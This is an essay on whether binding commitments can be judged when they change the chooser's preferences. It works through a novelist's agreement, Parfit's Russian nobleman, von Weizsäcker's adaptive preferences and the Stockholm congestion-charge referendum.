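Even a perfect trial of this kind could not settle whether people were right to bind themselves. Suppose it found that writers who sign an agreement to give up journalism come to want different things from writers who don't sign. Each group would then judge the agreement by preferences that its decision had helped to form, and both sets of preferences may differ from those the writers held when they decided.

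### Self-confirming and self-undermining bindings

Let B be the novelist's life under the agreement and F her life without it. Let u_B be the preferences she will have if bound, and u_F those she will have if free. Either set can rank both lives, including the one she does not lead.

A binding is self-confirming if

u_B(B) > u_B(F) and u_F(F) > u_F(B)

She would endorse it if bound and reject it if left free. It is self-undermining if both rankings are reversed:

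u_B(F) > u_B(B) and u_F(B) > u_F(F)

Suppose she has a 0.8 chance of finishing her novel under the agreement and a 0.4 chance without it, and can do journalism only if she stays free. If she signs, she comes to look down on magazines, and values a finished novel at 10 and journalism at 0. If she stays free, she settles into life as a journalist, and values the novel at 5 and journalism at 4. The agreement is then self-confirming, because the values she holds after signing favor having signed.

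| Preferences | Life under the agreement | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| u_B, if she signs | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 + 0 = 4 |
| u_F, if she stays free | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.4 × 5 + 4 = 6 |

Now suppose she always values the novel at 10 but wants journalism more when she cannot have it. She values journalism at 6 under the agreement, but if she were free, she would soon tire of it and value it at 0. This makes the agreement self-undermining.

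| Preferences | Life under the agreement | Life without it |
|---|---|---|
| u_B, if she signs | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 + 6 = 10 |
| u_F, if she stays free | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.4 × 10 + 0 = 4 |

Hare and Hedden (2015) introduced similar terms for single choices in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. As Pettigrew (2018) explains them in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a self-reinforcing choice is one that a person comes to think best once she has made it, and a self-frustrating choice is one that she comes to think worst. Signing and staying free are both self-reinforcing when a binding is self-confirming, and both self-frustrating when it is self-undermining.

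### Why later contentment proves little

In the self-confirming case, a novelist who signs will be glad that she did, but she would also have been glad if she had stayed free. So neither the contentment she expects before signing nor the contentment she feels afterward is evidence that signing is the better decision.

Pettigrew finds two faults in the reasoning he calls "I'll be glad I did it". First, it leaves out what the person wants now. He imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, knowing that he will get caught up in whichever he reads and be glad he picked it. If he would much rather read the romance today, that preference should decide, because he would later be glad of either choice.

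Second, it makes the wrong comparison. A glad novelist compares her life under the agreement with the life she gave up, and judges both by u_B. For Pettigrew, the later preferences that matter for each life are the ones she would have in it, so he would compare u_B(B) with u_F(F). His example is a choice between two set meals. One ends with lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes the diner love sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The other ends with chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes him hate both desserts, but hate the ice cream slightly less. He should choose the meal with sorbet, although he will then wish the dessert were ice cream.

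Regret, like gladness, proves little about whether a binding was wise. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the book can meet, and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. The novelist in the self-undermining table also regrets either choice, but signing leads to a life she values at 8 and staying free leads to one she values at 4. If the two rows use the same scale, she should sign.

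A similar problem arises with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. Pettigrew discusses a concern that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards. If the nudge changed their values, they may approve of it only because of that change.

The novelist's later contentment can still be informative if it rests on something she has learned. If she is glad because the finished book sold well enough to pay her debts, her reason is one she would have accepted before signing. Her contentment would also be more informative if most writers who don't sign regret it, since that would show that writers don't automatically become content with whatever they chose.

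### The novelist's decision by her original preferences

One way to avoid two competing later judges is to use only the preferences she has when she decides. Suppose she then values a finished novel at 10 and journalism at 2. If she stays free, she keeps her journalism and has a 0.4 chance of finishing the novel, for an expected value of 4 + 2 = 6. If she signs, she gives up journalism. Her chance of finishing then rises to 0.8 if she stays keen, for an expected value of 8, but falls to 0.2 if the agreement makes her lose interest in the novel, for an expected value of 2.

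Let *q* be the probability that being bound kills the aim. Signing is then worth

8(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 8 − 6*q*

| Probability that binding kills the aim, *q* | Value of signing | Value of staying free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |

She should sign only if *q* is below 1/3. The limit depends on how much she needs the agreement. If her chance of finishing without it were 0.3, she could accept a *q* of up to 1/2. If journalism were worth 4 to her, no value of *q* would make signing the better choice.

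Nobody has measured *q*, but by this calculation she only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below one in three.

It also treats her loss of interest as bad only because that makes the book less likely. If she also wants to keep caring about fiction, she should accept less risk.

When the novelist loses interest in the novel, the agreement may turn out badly by her later preferences as well as her original ones. Suppose she ends up valuing a finished novel at 1 and journalism at 2. Her life under the agreement is then worth 0.2 to her, and the life she gave up is worth 2.4. The two sets of preferences conflict when she has lost interest in the novel but likes the life the agreement gave her.

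### Letting the original preferences rule

Derek Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman is the best-known defence of holding a person to earlier preferences. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist count who will inherit large estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will then give the land to the peasants who farm it. He has watched other young socialists lose their ideals, so he arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks. When his father dies years later, Pyotr has become thoroughly bourgeois and asks her to cancel it.

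Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the man Anna made her promise to, so he cannot release her.

One objection is that if the older man is someone else, the younger one seems to have given away land that another person was going to inherit. Parfit can reply that the relation he has in mind, connectedness, comes in degrees. It consists in shared memories, beliefs and values, so the older Pyotr might be connected enough to the younger to inherit but not enough to cancel the promise. But a simpler explanation is that Anna promised to refuse exactly this request, and the promise would have been useless if the request could release her.

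Many readers probably also side with the young count because they prefer his politics. In a reversed version of the story, a greedy young count fears that he will become generous and makes his wife promise to stop him from giving his land away. When he later begs her to let him help the peasants, it is much less clear that she should refuse. The original case is therefore weak evidence that earlier preferences should win merely because they came first.

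Pyotr would have become bourgeois even without his document, whereas the novelist's agreement may itself turn her into someone who objects to it. This makes it harder for her to claim that she is only defending her aim against an outside influence.

A better reason for trusting the earlier preferences, and the one Verbeek relies on, is that later judgement may be unreliable. The later preferences still count for something. Verbeek's Ulysses knows he will want to stop at a bar on his way home, and he gives that wish some weight, but less than full weight, because he may judge less well once he is standing outside it.

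On this account, the novelist should discount a plea she makes while an editor is waiting on the phone, but it is harder to justify discounting a settled view she reaches after two years of thinking about her life.

### Letting the later preferences rule

The obvious reason to judge a binding by later preferences is that they belong to the person who has to live with the result. But "later preferences" could mean u_B or u_F, and these disagree in both of the novelist's tables.

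Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "Big Decisions" (2006) is an early treatment of choices of this kind. According to Pettigrew, the big decisions of her title are those that change a person's values. The novelist may not know beforehand whether a decision is big in this sense, since she could spend three years under the agreement and still have much the same values. But she can estimate the chance that a decision will prove big, as she does with *q*, and take more care when the chance is high.

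Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a more basic doubt about whether people can judge such a change in advance. Some experiences change people's core preferences, and nobody can know what these experiences are like without having them. Her main example is having a first child. People normally decide by imagining how each outcome would feel. Paul argues that nobody can do this properly for a transformative experience, so someone considering parenthood cannot tell what it would be worth to her or work out whether to choose it.

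Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa replied in 2015 that one can learn how good an experience is without knowing how it feels, for example by asking people who have had it. The novelist could talk to writers who have spent years in seclusion. Paul thinks such evidence is too coarse for a particular person to predict how she will respond, and that a choice based on it would not be authentic.

She proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That question suits someone curious about parenthood better than someone who binds herself. The novelist signs to finish a book, and finding out who she would become is at most a side benefit.

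Paul's doubt is a weaker objection to the calculation from original preferences, because the novelist can make that calculation without knowing how it would feel to have lost interest. She needs to know how likely she is to lose interest and what this would do to the book.

### Counting only what both sets share

Another answer is to act only on preferences that survive the change. If the novelist would favour the agreement by her original preferences, by u_B and by u_F, she has no grounds to object to it. But u_B and u_F conflict by definition on self-confirming and self-undermining bindings, so this rule gives no guidance in the cases that are hard to judge.

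Its defenders could reply that shared preferences can settle the details. A novelist may want to stay solvent and healthy whether she is committed to writing or has lost interest. In either case, she would then accept a clause that ends the agreement if she falls ill or into debt.

Agreement can also be superficial, which is one of Pettigrew's reasons for not simply combining people's final rankings. The novelist may approve of the binding at first because it protects her book, and three years later because she enjoys the quiet, even though she no longer cares whether she writes. Her approval would then have outlasted the aim the binding was meant to protect.

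### Weighing earlier and later preferences

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a kind of company made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. She should use her own current beliefs, because they already take account of whatever evidence she has. But she should not use only her own values, because the other selves could fairly complain if she ignored theirs. In a simple version with one earlier and one later set of preferences, the value of an option is

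V = sum over s of P(s) × [(1 − w_s) × u_0(s) + w_s × u_1(s)]

Here P(s) is the probability she now gives to outcome *s*, u_0 is the outcome's value under her original preferences, u_1 is its value to the person she becomes in that outcome, and w_s is the weight she gives to that person.

Suppose *q* is 1/2. By her original preferences, signing is worth 5 and staying free 6, so she should not sign. But suppose that if she does lose interest in the novel, she will come to love her secluded life and value it at 10. Signing is then worth

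0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × [(1 − w) × 2 + w × 10] = 5 + 4*w*

If she gives her later preferences a weight above 1/4, she should sign. At that weight, the likely loss of her aim counts in favor of the agreement, because she will be so pleased with what replaces it.

Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, because it recommends bending one's values to fit the world. If present and later selves get equal weight, a person in an oppressive society might do better to learn to approve of the oppression than to fight it with modest success. In a more ordinary example, Aneri is choosing between police work, which she now values at 2, and conservation work, which she values at 6. If joining the police would make her value police work at 18, she should join if her later self gets a weight above 1/4. The example rests on a 2014 study by Bardi and colleagues, which Pettigrew reads as evidence that police training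 itself changes people's values.

His reply is to give less weight to selves whose values lie further from the present ones, at least on matters that affect the decision. He tests this on Fernando, who can sign a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. Suppose Fernando values giving at 6 and keeping the money at 4, and his later self values giving at 4. If the later self always has a weight of 0.2, his preference prevails once he values keeping the money at more than 12. It seems wrong that the later self should win simply by becoming more extreme. Reducing his weight as his values move away from Fernando's can prevent this, but only if the weight falls fast enough, and it is unclear what would justify one rate over another.

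Weighting by closeness also favours what a person already values, a bias that matters in collective choice too. In Pettigrew's example, Giang takes everything seriously and would like to care a little more about fun. The rule suits him because he wants only a small change, but it would give little weight to a much wiser self with very different values.

The rule's answer also depends on how finely a person describes her options, a weakness that Pettigrew admits but thinks he can repair. Suppose the novelist weights her original and later preferences equally if she stays keen, but gives the later ones a weight of only 0.2 if she loses interest. If she values the two results separately, signing is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 5.8, which is less than the 6 for staying free. If she treats signing as a single outcome, its value under her original preferences is 5 whether or not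 she stays keen. The total is then 0.5 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) = 6.25, so she should sign. The first answer is more trustworthy because the second calculation uses the same 5 for a good result and a bad one.

Finally, any mixture needs a common scale, so that a 10 after the change means as much as a 10 before it. Some philosophers deny that such comparisons make sense, even between one person's earlier and later selves. The novelist could try to measure both sets of preferences against something she has always valued equally, such as time with her family, but the agreement may have changed how much she values that too.

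### When people choose their own preferences

The economic model in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar mixture to explain how people come to have their values. In the model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. When they consider a new worldview, they give a weight λ to the one they hold now and 1 − λ to the one they would hold. A lower λ means a more flexible mindset.

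Suppose the novelist can think like an author, who values a life of writing at 8 and one of journalism at 2, or like a journalist, who values writing at 3 and journalism at 10. Someone who thinks like an author and is free to do either will value becoming a journalist at

(1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 2 = 10 − 8λ

She will switch only if this exceeds 8, which requires λ to be below 1/4. Someone who already thinks like a journalist will never switch, because becoming an author is worth at most 8 to her and she already has 10. So with λ above 1/4, both keep the worldview they started with. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in settings like this, the starting point decides where a person ends up, and that a high enough λ keeps her there. They also show that if one worldview makes people happier whatever they do, even fairly inflexible people can move to it in stages.

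A binding changes the result. If a writer who thinks like a journalist signs the agreement because she needs the advance, she can then only write, which is worth 3 to her. Thinking like an author would be worth 8 − 5λ, which is more than 3 unless she is completely inflexible, so she adopts the author's worldview. She keeps that worldview after the agreement ends if λ is above 1/4. She was right to sign by her new values but wrong by her old ones. This is one way a self-confirming binding could arise in the model.

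People can choose jobs and friends that will change their values, as Aneri and Giang know, which weakens the objection that people cannot adopt values at will. A more serious limitation for judging a binding is that λ describes how much a person favours her current outlook, not how much she should.

None of these answers works for every binding, but the original preferences seem the best starting point for someone deciding whether to sign. They are the only ones she certainly has, and the agreement is meant to serve them. Later preferences deserve more weight when they rest on new information or on judgement she has no reason to distrust. She cannot know in advance which kind of change she will go through, so she has reason to write some protection into the agreement.

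### Ways out and what they cost

A trial period or an exit clause would let the novelist leave if she lost interest, but she might also use it when she was merely tempted. Suppose she can leave early enough to get the full benefit of returning to journalism. Judged by her original preferences, leaving raises the value of her position from 2 to 4 if she has lost interest, because her chance of finishing stays at 0.2 and she regains journalism. If she is still keen, leaving lowers the value from 8 to 6. The table compares four versions of the agreement.

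| Version of the agreement | Value of signing | Value if *q* = 0.2 | Better than staying free if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way out | 8 − 6*q* | 6.8 | 0.33 |
| She can leave on request, and half the time does so while still keen | 7 − 3*q* | 6.4 | 0.33 |
| A reviewer wrongly releases one keen writer in ten and spots half of those who have lost interest | 7.8 − 4.8*q* | 6.84 | 0.38 |
| A reviewer is always right | 8 − 4*q* | 7.2 | 0.5 |

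If *x* is the chance that she leaves on request while still keen, a free exit is better than no exit only when *x* is below *q*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.2, *x* must be below a quarter. People usually bind themselves because they expect to give in more often than that.

A notice period is an easy way to reduce misuse, and two weeks seem to have been enough at the Denver addiction centre. But a delay only filters out wishes that pass quickly, so it does not help to tell a lasting craving from a real loss of the aim. Even an unused exit has a drawback. Like the students who could exchange their photographs, the novelist may settle less well into her choice if she knows she could undo it.

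A trial period is also hard to time. After six weeks she may not have changed yet, so she would learn little from the trial about the risk. After two years she may have changed so much that she can no longer say whether her earlier self would want her to continue.

A reviewer could judge this better than she can, provided that the agreement has not changed his preferences too. He needs a better test than whether she is happy. Verbeek's account of plans suggests a rule, since it holds that only new information gives grounds for reconsidering a plan. The reviewer could ask what she has learned since she signed, and whether she would have accepted it as a reason to stop when she signed. A diagnosis or an honest report that the draft is hopeless would pass. The rule's drawback is that it would exclude a sudden conviction that magazines matter more than novels, even if that conviction were correct.

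The choice of reviewer matters too. Her publisher has a stake in the book, and a friend may give in as Coleridge's hired man did. Judging by the table, a mediocre reviewer is hardly better than none, so a long search for a good one may be worthwhile only when *q* is fairly high.

With an expiry date, nobody has to judge anyone's sincerity. The agreement ends on a fixed day whatever she feels, so she has nothing to argue about before then. The drawback is that a visible end may revive the temptation, as landing did for the flight attendants who smoked, and a three-year agreement won't fully protect a book that takes four. Although she gets her options back when the agreement ends, that doesn't restore her old preferences.

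If the agreement can be renewed, it will already have changed the person who decides whether to renew it. She will renew a self-confirming binding every time, but she will refuse to renew a self-undermining one, regret refusing once she is free, and sign again. A better arrangement would require her to spend several months free before she could renew, with her original statement of the agreement's purpose in front of her. By then she would have some experience of life with and without the agreement, though a writer who still needed it would spend those months without it.

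## Collective choice when the outcome changes the voters

Welfare economics ranks policies by how well they satisfy the preferences of the people affected, and social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings into one. Both usually take the preferences as given. If a policy changes what people want, a town that has adopted it and a town that has not may each vote to keep what they have, and neither vote shows whether adopting the policy is better.

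Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, a German economist, has worked on this problem since 1971. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he asks how anyone can evaluate an economic system by a standard that changes with the system. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have kept the assumption of fixed preferences for so long. They wanted to judge policies only by what the people concerned want, a principle he calls normative individualism, and they saw no way to do so if the policies shaped those wants.

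### The fox's opinion of the grapes

Elster raises the problem in *Sour grapes* as an objection to utilitarians who judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants. Suppose someone has to decide whether to let the fox have the grapes. Since the fox thinks they are sour, a utilitarian would see no loss in denying them to him. But he came to think so because he could not have them, so his opinion cannot justify the denial.

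This removes only one argument for keeping the grapes from the fox. It does not show that he should get them, since another animal might need them more. The same reasoning applies to policies that people come to like only because they have to live with them.

### Preferences that follow consumption

Von Weizsäcker also uses the term "adaptive preferences", but for something wider than sour grapes. He means that people value what they have, compared with the alternatives, more than they would if they had something else, which he also calls preference conservatism. It covers both the fox and someone who chose her flat freely and has grown attached to it.

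*Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (von Weizsäcker, 2012) cites a well-known experiment in which half the students in a class each receive a coffee mug. On average, the owners ask substantially more to give up their mug than the others would pay for one.

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, gives the exact definition. Suppose a person consumes the same basket of goods, *x*, for a long time. Her preferences settle down to what he calls the preferences induced by *x*, written ρ(*x*). They are adaptive if, for any two baskets *x* and *y*,

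if *y* is preferred to *x* under ρ(*x*), then *y* is preferred to *x* under ρ(*y*)

and if the same holds with "at least as good as" in place of "preferred to". For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. Fixed preferences satisfy the definition too, as a special case.

The definition allows people to prefer *x* when they are used to *x* and *y* when they are used to *y*, which is the pattern of a self-confirming binding. It rules out the reverse, where people always want the thing they don't have. Von Weizsäcker illustrates this with a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys it back for €700. If someone then gives him €200, he is back where he started, even though he gained at every step by his preferences at the time. Von Weizsäcker argues that such people would lose money to traders until they learned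 better.

This rules out self-undermining bindings by assumption. The reactance experiments suggest that some people want an option more when it is threatened, at least if the restriction may not last. They do not test von Weizsäcker's definition directly, because his model bases preferences on past consumption and not on what is forbidden. But they are a reason to doubt that the definition holds everywhere.

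### Small steps and large jumps

When people accustomed to basket *x* prefer *x* and people accustomed to basket *y* prefer *y*, von Weizsäcker proposes looking for a sequence of small steps from one basket to the other. The sequence is improving if, at each step, people prefer the next basket according to the preferences their current basket has induced.

Suppose a town has 2 hectares of parkland and 12 of parking. To leave aside the problem of combining different opinions, let all the residents have the same preferences. If they are used to *x*₁ hectares of parkland and *x*₂ of parking, they give a plan with *y*₁ and *y*₂ the score

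x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂

The council is considering two layouts. The mixed layout has 4 hectares of parkland and 9 of parking. The green layout has 12 hectares of parkland and 6 of parking, and would also turn some derelict land into parks. This is a version of a two-good example from von Weizsäcker. Lower scores are better, and the current layout always scores 2.

| What residents are used to | Score of the old layout (2 and 12) | Score of the mixed layout (4 and 9) | Score of the green layout (12 and 6) |
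|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| Mixed layout | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Green layout | 6.50 | 3.67 | 2.00 |

Residents who are used to the old layout would vote against moving straight to the green one, but they would accept the mixed layout. Once they were used to that, they would accept the green layout too.

No series of steps that residents accept can lead from the green layout back to the old one, because each accepted step raises the product of parkland and parking. Any plan that scores below 2 has a higher product than the present layout. The product is 24 for the old layout, 36 for the mixed one and 72 for the green one. Von Weizsäcker would therefore regard the green layout as superior to the old one, although the residents of the old town would reject it in a direct vote between the two.

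His two theorems give general conditions under which this kind of comparison works. The first is that an improving sequence never returns to its starting point if preferences are adaptive. It requires three assumptions. Continuity means that a very small change in the baskets or in the preferences does not reverse a definite preference. Non-satiation means that people always prefer having more of every good. Regularity, the most important assumption, limits how preferences can change.

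The second theorem assumes that there are no circles. It keeps the assumptions of continuity and non-satiation, and adds that a person on a fixed budget will eventually buy the same basket whatever her initial preferences. It follows that her preferences are adaptive and that there is a fixed ranking, *V*, such that *V*(*y*) is greater than *V*(*x*) exactly when an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. In the town, the product of the two areas serves as *V*. *V* looks like an ordinary fixed preference, but it need not match what anyone wants at a given moment.

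The added assumption is strong. In Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen worldviews, a person's starting point can permanently determine where they end up. Von Weizsäcker discusses such cases separately and expects that people in them will often settle for something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best they could have reached.

Non-satiation also limits how the theory can model the fox. Together with continuity, it implies that he never considers himself worse off when he is given grapes and loses nothing else. He can only be unwilling to give up much for them. The theory therefore excludes the fox Elster was worried about, who would refuse free grapes because he is sure they are sour.

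### A circle of three options

Von Weizsäcker uses an abstract example with three options to show why he needs the extra assumptions. The options could be three uses for a town square: a car park (*x*), a market (*y*) and a park (*z*). All residents again agree with one another.

| What residents are used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, the car park | *y*, the market | *x*, the car park | *z*, the park |
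| *y*, the market | *z*, the park | *y*, the market | *x*, the car park |
| *z*, the park | *x*, the car park | *z*, the park | *y*, the market |

These preferences are adaptive. People with a car park want a market, and once they have the market they still prefer it to the car park. The same is true when they replace the market with a park, and then the park with a car park. Yet after three unanimous votes, the square is a car park again.

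The three rankings are also those of the best-known paradox in voting theory, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If three equal groups of voters held them at the same time, one majority would prefer the market to the car park, another the park to the market, and a third the car park to the park. The economist Christoph Vanberg points out in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment published in 2014, that conflict between one person's preferences at different times resembles conflict between different people. In this case, the two conflicts have exactly the same form.

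Regularity is the assumption that rules out the circle. An indifference curve joins baskets of goods that a person likes equally well. With two goods, regularity requires that if her preferences change, the old and new curves through a given basket either coincide or meet only at that basket.

The proof shortens the circle. Nobody accepts less of both goods, and if a step brings more of both, one can leave out the basket before it. Each remaining step therefore trades some of one good for some of the other. These trades can't all go in the same direction, because the person would keep gaining one good and never return to the start. So the direction must reverse at some point, say from *x* to *y* and then back towards *z*. Because the curves cross only once, she would have accepted *z* directly from *x*, and one can leave out *y*. Repeating this leaves a circle of two steps, which the definition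 of adaptive preferences forbids. On the square this shortcut fails, because residents used to the car park prefer it to the park.

With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker has to assume what he calls the triangle inequality as well as regularity. If people would go from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*, there must also be some mixture of *x* and *z* that would take them from *x* to *z*. He argues that people who resist change should not need a detour that involves more change.

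That is plausible for hectares of parkland, but the square may not allow a mixture. Many political decisions don't either. A country can join a union or stay out, and a law can permit divorce or forbid it. For such choices, adaptive preferences alone do not guarantee that a series of popular reforms will settle on an outcome.

### When a rule blocks the next step

Suppose the town has adopted the mixed layout, but its charter forbids reducing parking below 9 hectares. The residents now want the green layout, which the charter rules out. *V* still ranks the green layout higher, because it depends on which steps people would accept, not on which the law allows. *V* can therefore show that the charter leaves the residents worse off by their own long-run preferences, but not that they will ever get the green layout.

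A rule that forbids the intermediate layouts can have a larger effect than one that forbids the final layout. If the charter permitted only the old and green layouts, residents would reject the green one at every vote and stay in the old town indefinitely, which would keep their preferences as they were. Their refusals would then resemble the fox's opinion of the grapes, since the rule would help maintain the preference that seemed to justify it.

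But the charter may have been deliberate. People used to the old layout like the mixed layout best, the old one second and the green one least. If they foresee that the mixed layout will make them want the green one, their best plan is to adopt the mixed layout and forbid the move to the green one. This would be precommitment against a foreseen change of preference, and *V* will always count against it, because under *V* the preferences that people acquire along the way are decisive.

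Von Weizsäcker makes this choice openly in his Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even if they know their preferences will change, provided they don't expect the sequence to be circular. He calls this a rather weak assumption. But someone who binds herself against a change of mind may be refusing an improving sequence because she dislikes where it ends. The theorems describe where she would go if her later preferences always decided, but they don't settle whether her later or original preferences should decide.

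Vanberg makes a similar criticism with the example of bad habits. The axiom seems right for someone who learns the piano and comes to enjoy it, but much less so for someone who learns to enjoy alcohol or tobacco. A person who has not started drinking may not want to become a drinker, even if each drink would be what they wanted at the time. Vanberg adds that the axiom introduces preferences between whole sequences, while the rest of the theory deals only with preferences between baskets at a given moment.

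Vanberg also sees a risk of coercion. If *V* shows what is truly better for people, an adviser might recommend forcing them to move straight to it, as parents make a child practise the piano. In the town, the council could impose the green layout on residents who had just voted it down. He contrasts this with the view that people should be allowed to choose, which needs no single correct ranking and does not depend on whether preferences are adaptive.

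The 2013 draft already contained part of a reply. In it, von Weizsäcker defines liberty as a situation in which a choice is legitimate simply because the person made it, and says he is looking for gradual improvement instead of an overall best. On that reading, *V* gives a government a reason to offer the mixed layout but not to impose the green one. But he also welcomes entrepreneurs who carry out projects that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards.

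The reply is stronger for markets, where each customer can decline a new product, than for votes, where the resulting policy applies to everyone. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), von Weizsäcker still aims to combine individual liberty with a welfare economics of changing preferences.

### What people notice about their options

The square's residents can be described as keeping the same values while their preferences change, using an account that the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013). On this account, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options matter to her at the time (the "motivationally salient" ones) and on her fixed way of weighing combinations of properties. Her preferences change when some properties become salient or stop being salient.

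If the square has a car park, people might think about trade. A market brings the most customers, a car park brings some, and a park brings hardly any. If the square has a market, they might notice the fumes from delivery vans and think about clean air, which puts the park first and the car park last. If it has a park, they might think mostly about where to leave the car. The car park is best for that, and the park is second because it leaves the kerbside spaces free, while market traders fill them. These are the three rankings in the table, so a fixed way of weighing properties does not prevent the circle.

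It does suggest a remedy. Residents could be asked to rank the three uses with trade, air and parking all in mind. If they can weigh these properties together, they will have one ranking instead of three. But it is difficult to decide which properties belong on the list. A council that wants a market can leave out air, and Dietrich and List's model describes how preferences respond to salience but does not specify what ought to be salient.

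Their account also makes it harder to test whether a basic preference has changed. A resident whose attention has shifted from trade to air may have learned nothing and may value both as much as before. If reminding her about trade restores her old ranking, saying that the market had changed her values would be misleading.

### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, a British economist, would avoid these difficulties by judging policies by people's opportunities instead of their preferences. He and Alistair Munro had earlier proved a theorem that von Weizsäcker considers similar to his own second theorem. But in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden argues that what matters is people's opportunity to get whatever they might want, even if their preferences are unstable or inconsistent. The fox is then an easy case, because keeping him from the grapes deprives him of an opportunity,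 whatever he says about them.

Sugden's opportunity criterion deals less easily with precommitment, which takes opportunities away on purpose. Its standard is the "responsible person", who regards her past and future choices as her own and does not ask anyone to restrict them. Christian Schubert objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that this assumes people who are unsure of their future preferences would reject every kind of self-constraint. He thinks the responsible person is psychologically unconvincing, and so a poor model for principles that real people are supposed to agree on.

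Some evidence supports each view. When Dean and McNeill offered payment contracts for doing sums, far more people wanted flexibility than commitment. But about one in ten smokers offered a locked account on Mindanao took it, and they were not obviously making a mistake.

The disagreement is partly about which opportunities to count. A smoker who is allowed to lock up her savings has an extra option today but fewer options for the next six months. If nobody may sell her such an account, she keeps the later options and loses the present one. We can't tell which arrangement is better by counting opportunities unless we also judge whether her earlier or later choice matters more.

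There is a reasonable case for letting an individual choose whether to bind herself, because she bears the consequences. The case is weaker for a town charter, because a majority can use it to take opportunities away from neighbours who voted against it and from future residents.

### The Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm let people live with a congestion charge before voting on it. During a trial from 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid to cross a line around the inner city on weekdays, with higher charges at busy times. Traffic across the line fell by about a fifth. The city held a referendum on 17 September, after the charge had stopped. The charge became permanent in August 2007.

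*The Stockholm Congestion Charges – 5 Years On* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports how public support for the charge changed. In the autumn before the trial, just over a third of the city's residents said they would vote for the charge. In the referendum, about 53 per cent did, excluding blank votes. Support rose to roughly two thirds after the charge became permanent, and to about 70 per cent within a few years.

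If the city had voted in 2005, it would probably have rejected the charge, and by 2011 it would have voted to keep it. Each majority preferred the arrangement it was living under, as preference conservatism predicts. The referendum is more informative than the later polls because the charge had been off for seven weeks when people voted, so they had recent experience of both arrangements. However, seven weeks may be too short for the effects of the trial to wear off.

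New beliefs could also explain the change. Many people had doubted that the charge would reduce traffic, and then saw emptier streets. In *The Unexpected "Yes"* (2011), Eliasson and Jonsson found that support depended most on what people believed about the charge's effects and on their general concern for the environment. This is consistent with people changing their minds because the charge worked. But people who already liked the charge may have been more willing to believe that it worked, and a survey of this kind cannot separate these explanations.

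Better evidence comes from Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013. *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) compares surveys from before and after. Support rose too, but changes in people's beliefs about the effects, in their own gains and losses, and in related attitudes did not account for most of the rise. The paper attributes the rest largely to status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, which is close to von Weizsäcker's idea. This is an explanation by elimination, so something the surveys did not measure could also be responsible.

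A change in salience is one possible explanation for the shift in opinion. Politicians in Stockholm presented the payment as an environmental charge, although it was legally a tax. A resident who first thought of it as a tax on driving and later as a measure for cleaner air might have come to support it without changing their values or their beliefs about traffic.

How much weight the referendum deserves depends on why voters changed their minds. If they had learned that the charge worked, the 2006 majority was better informed than the 2005 majority and had the stronger claim. If they had only got used to paying, their approval was no better a justification than the fox's scorn for the grapes. But the opposition of 2005 would then be equally suspect, because those voters had got used to driving into the city for free.

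Experiencing the charge did not persuade everyone to support it. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes that September, and most rejected it. Their residents had experienced the same seven months of the charge, but many of them paid to drive in and did not live on the quieter streets.

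## When a group binds itself

A novelist who signs away the right to do journalism gives up only her own options, whereas the Stockholm referendum also settled the matter for everyone who had voted against the charge. This difference between a person and a group is the main reason Elster gave up his 1979 argument that some democratic institutions are a society's way of binding itself.

### Elster's change of mind

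The argument is much older than Elster. He notes in *Ulises revisitado* that Spinoza compared kings who tell their judges to disregard the king himself with Ulysses ordering his crew to ignore his pleas. Elster's examples in 1979 were independent central banks and periodic elections. In a passage that Rothwell quotes, Elster called elections "the electorate's method of binding itself". By 2000 he thought this was a mistake and wrote, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." What politicians want probably explains why voters cannot dismiss their representatives whenever they like.

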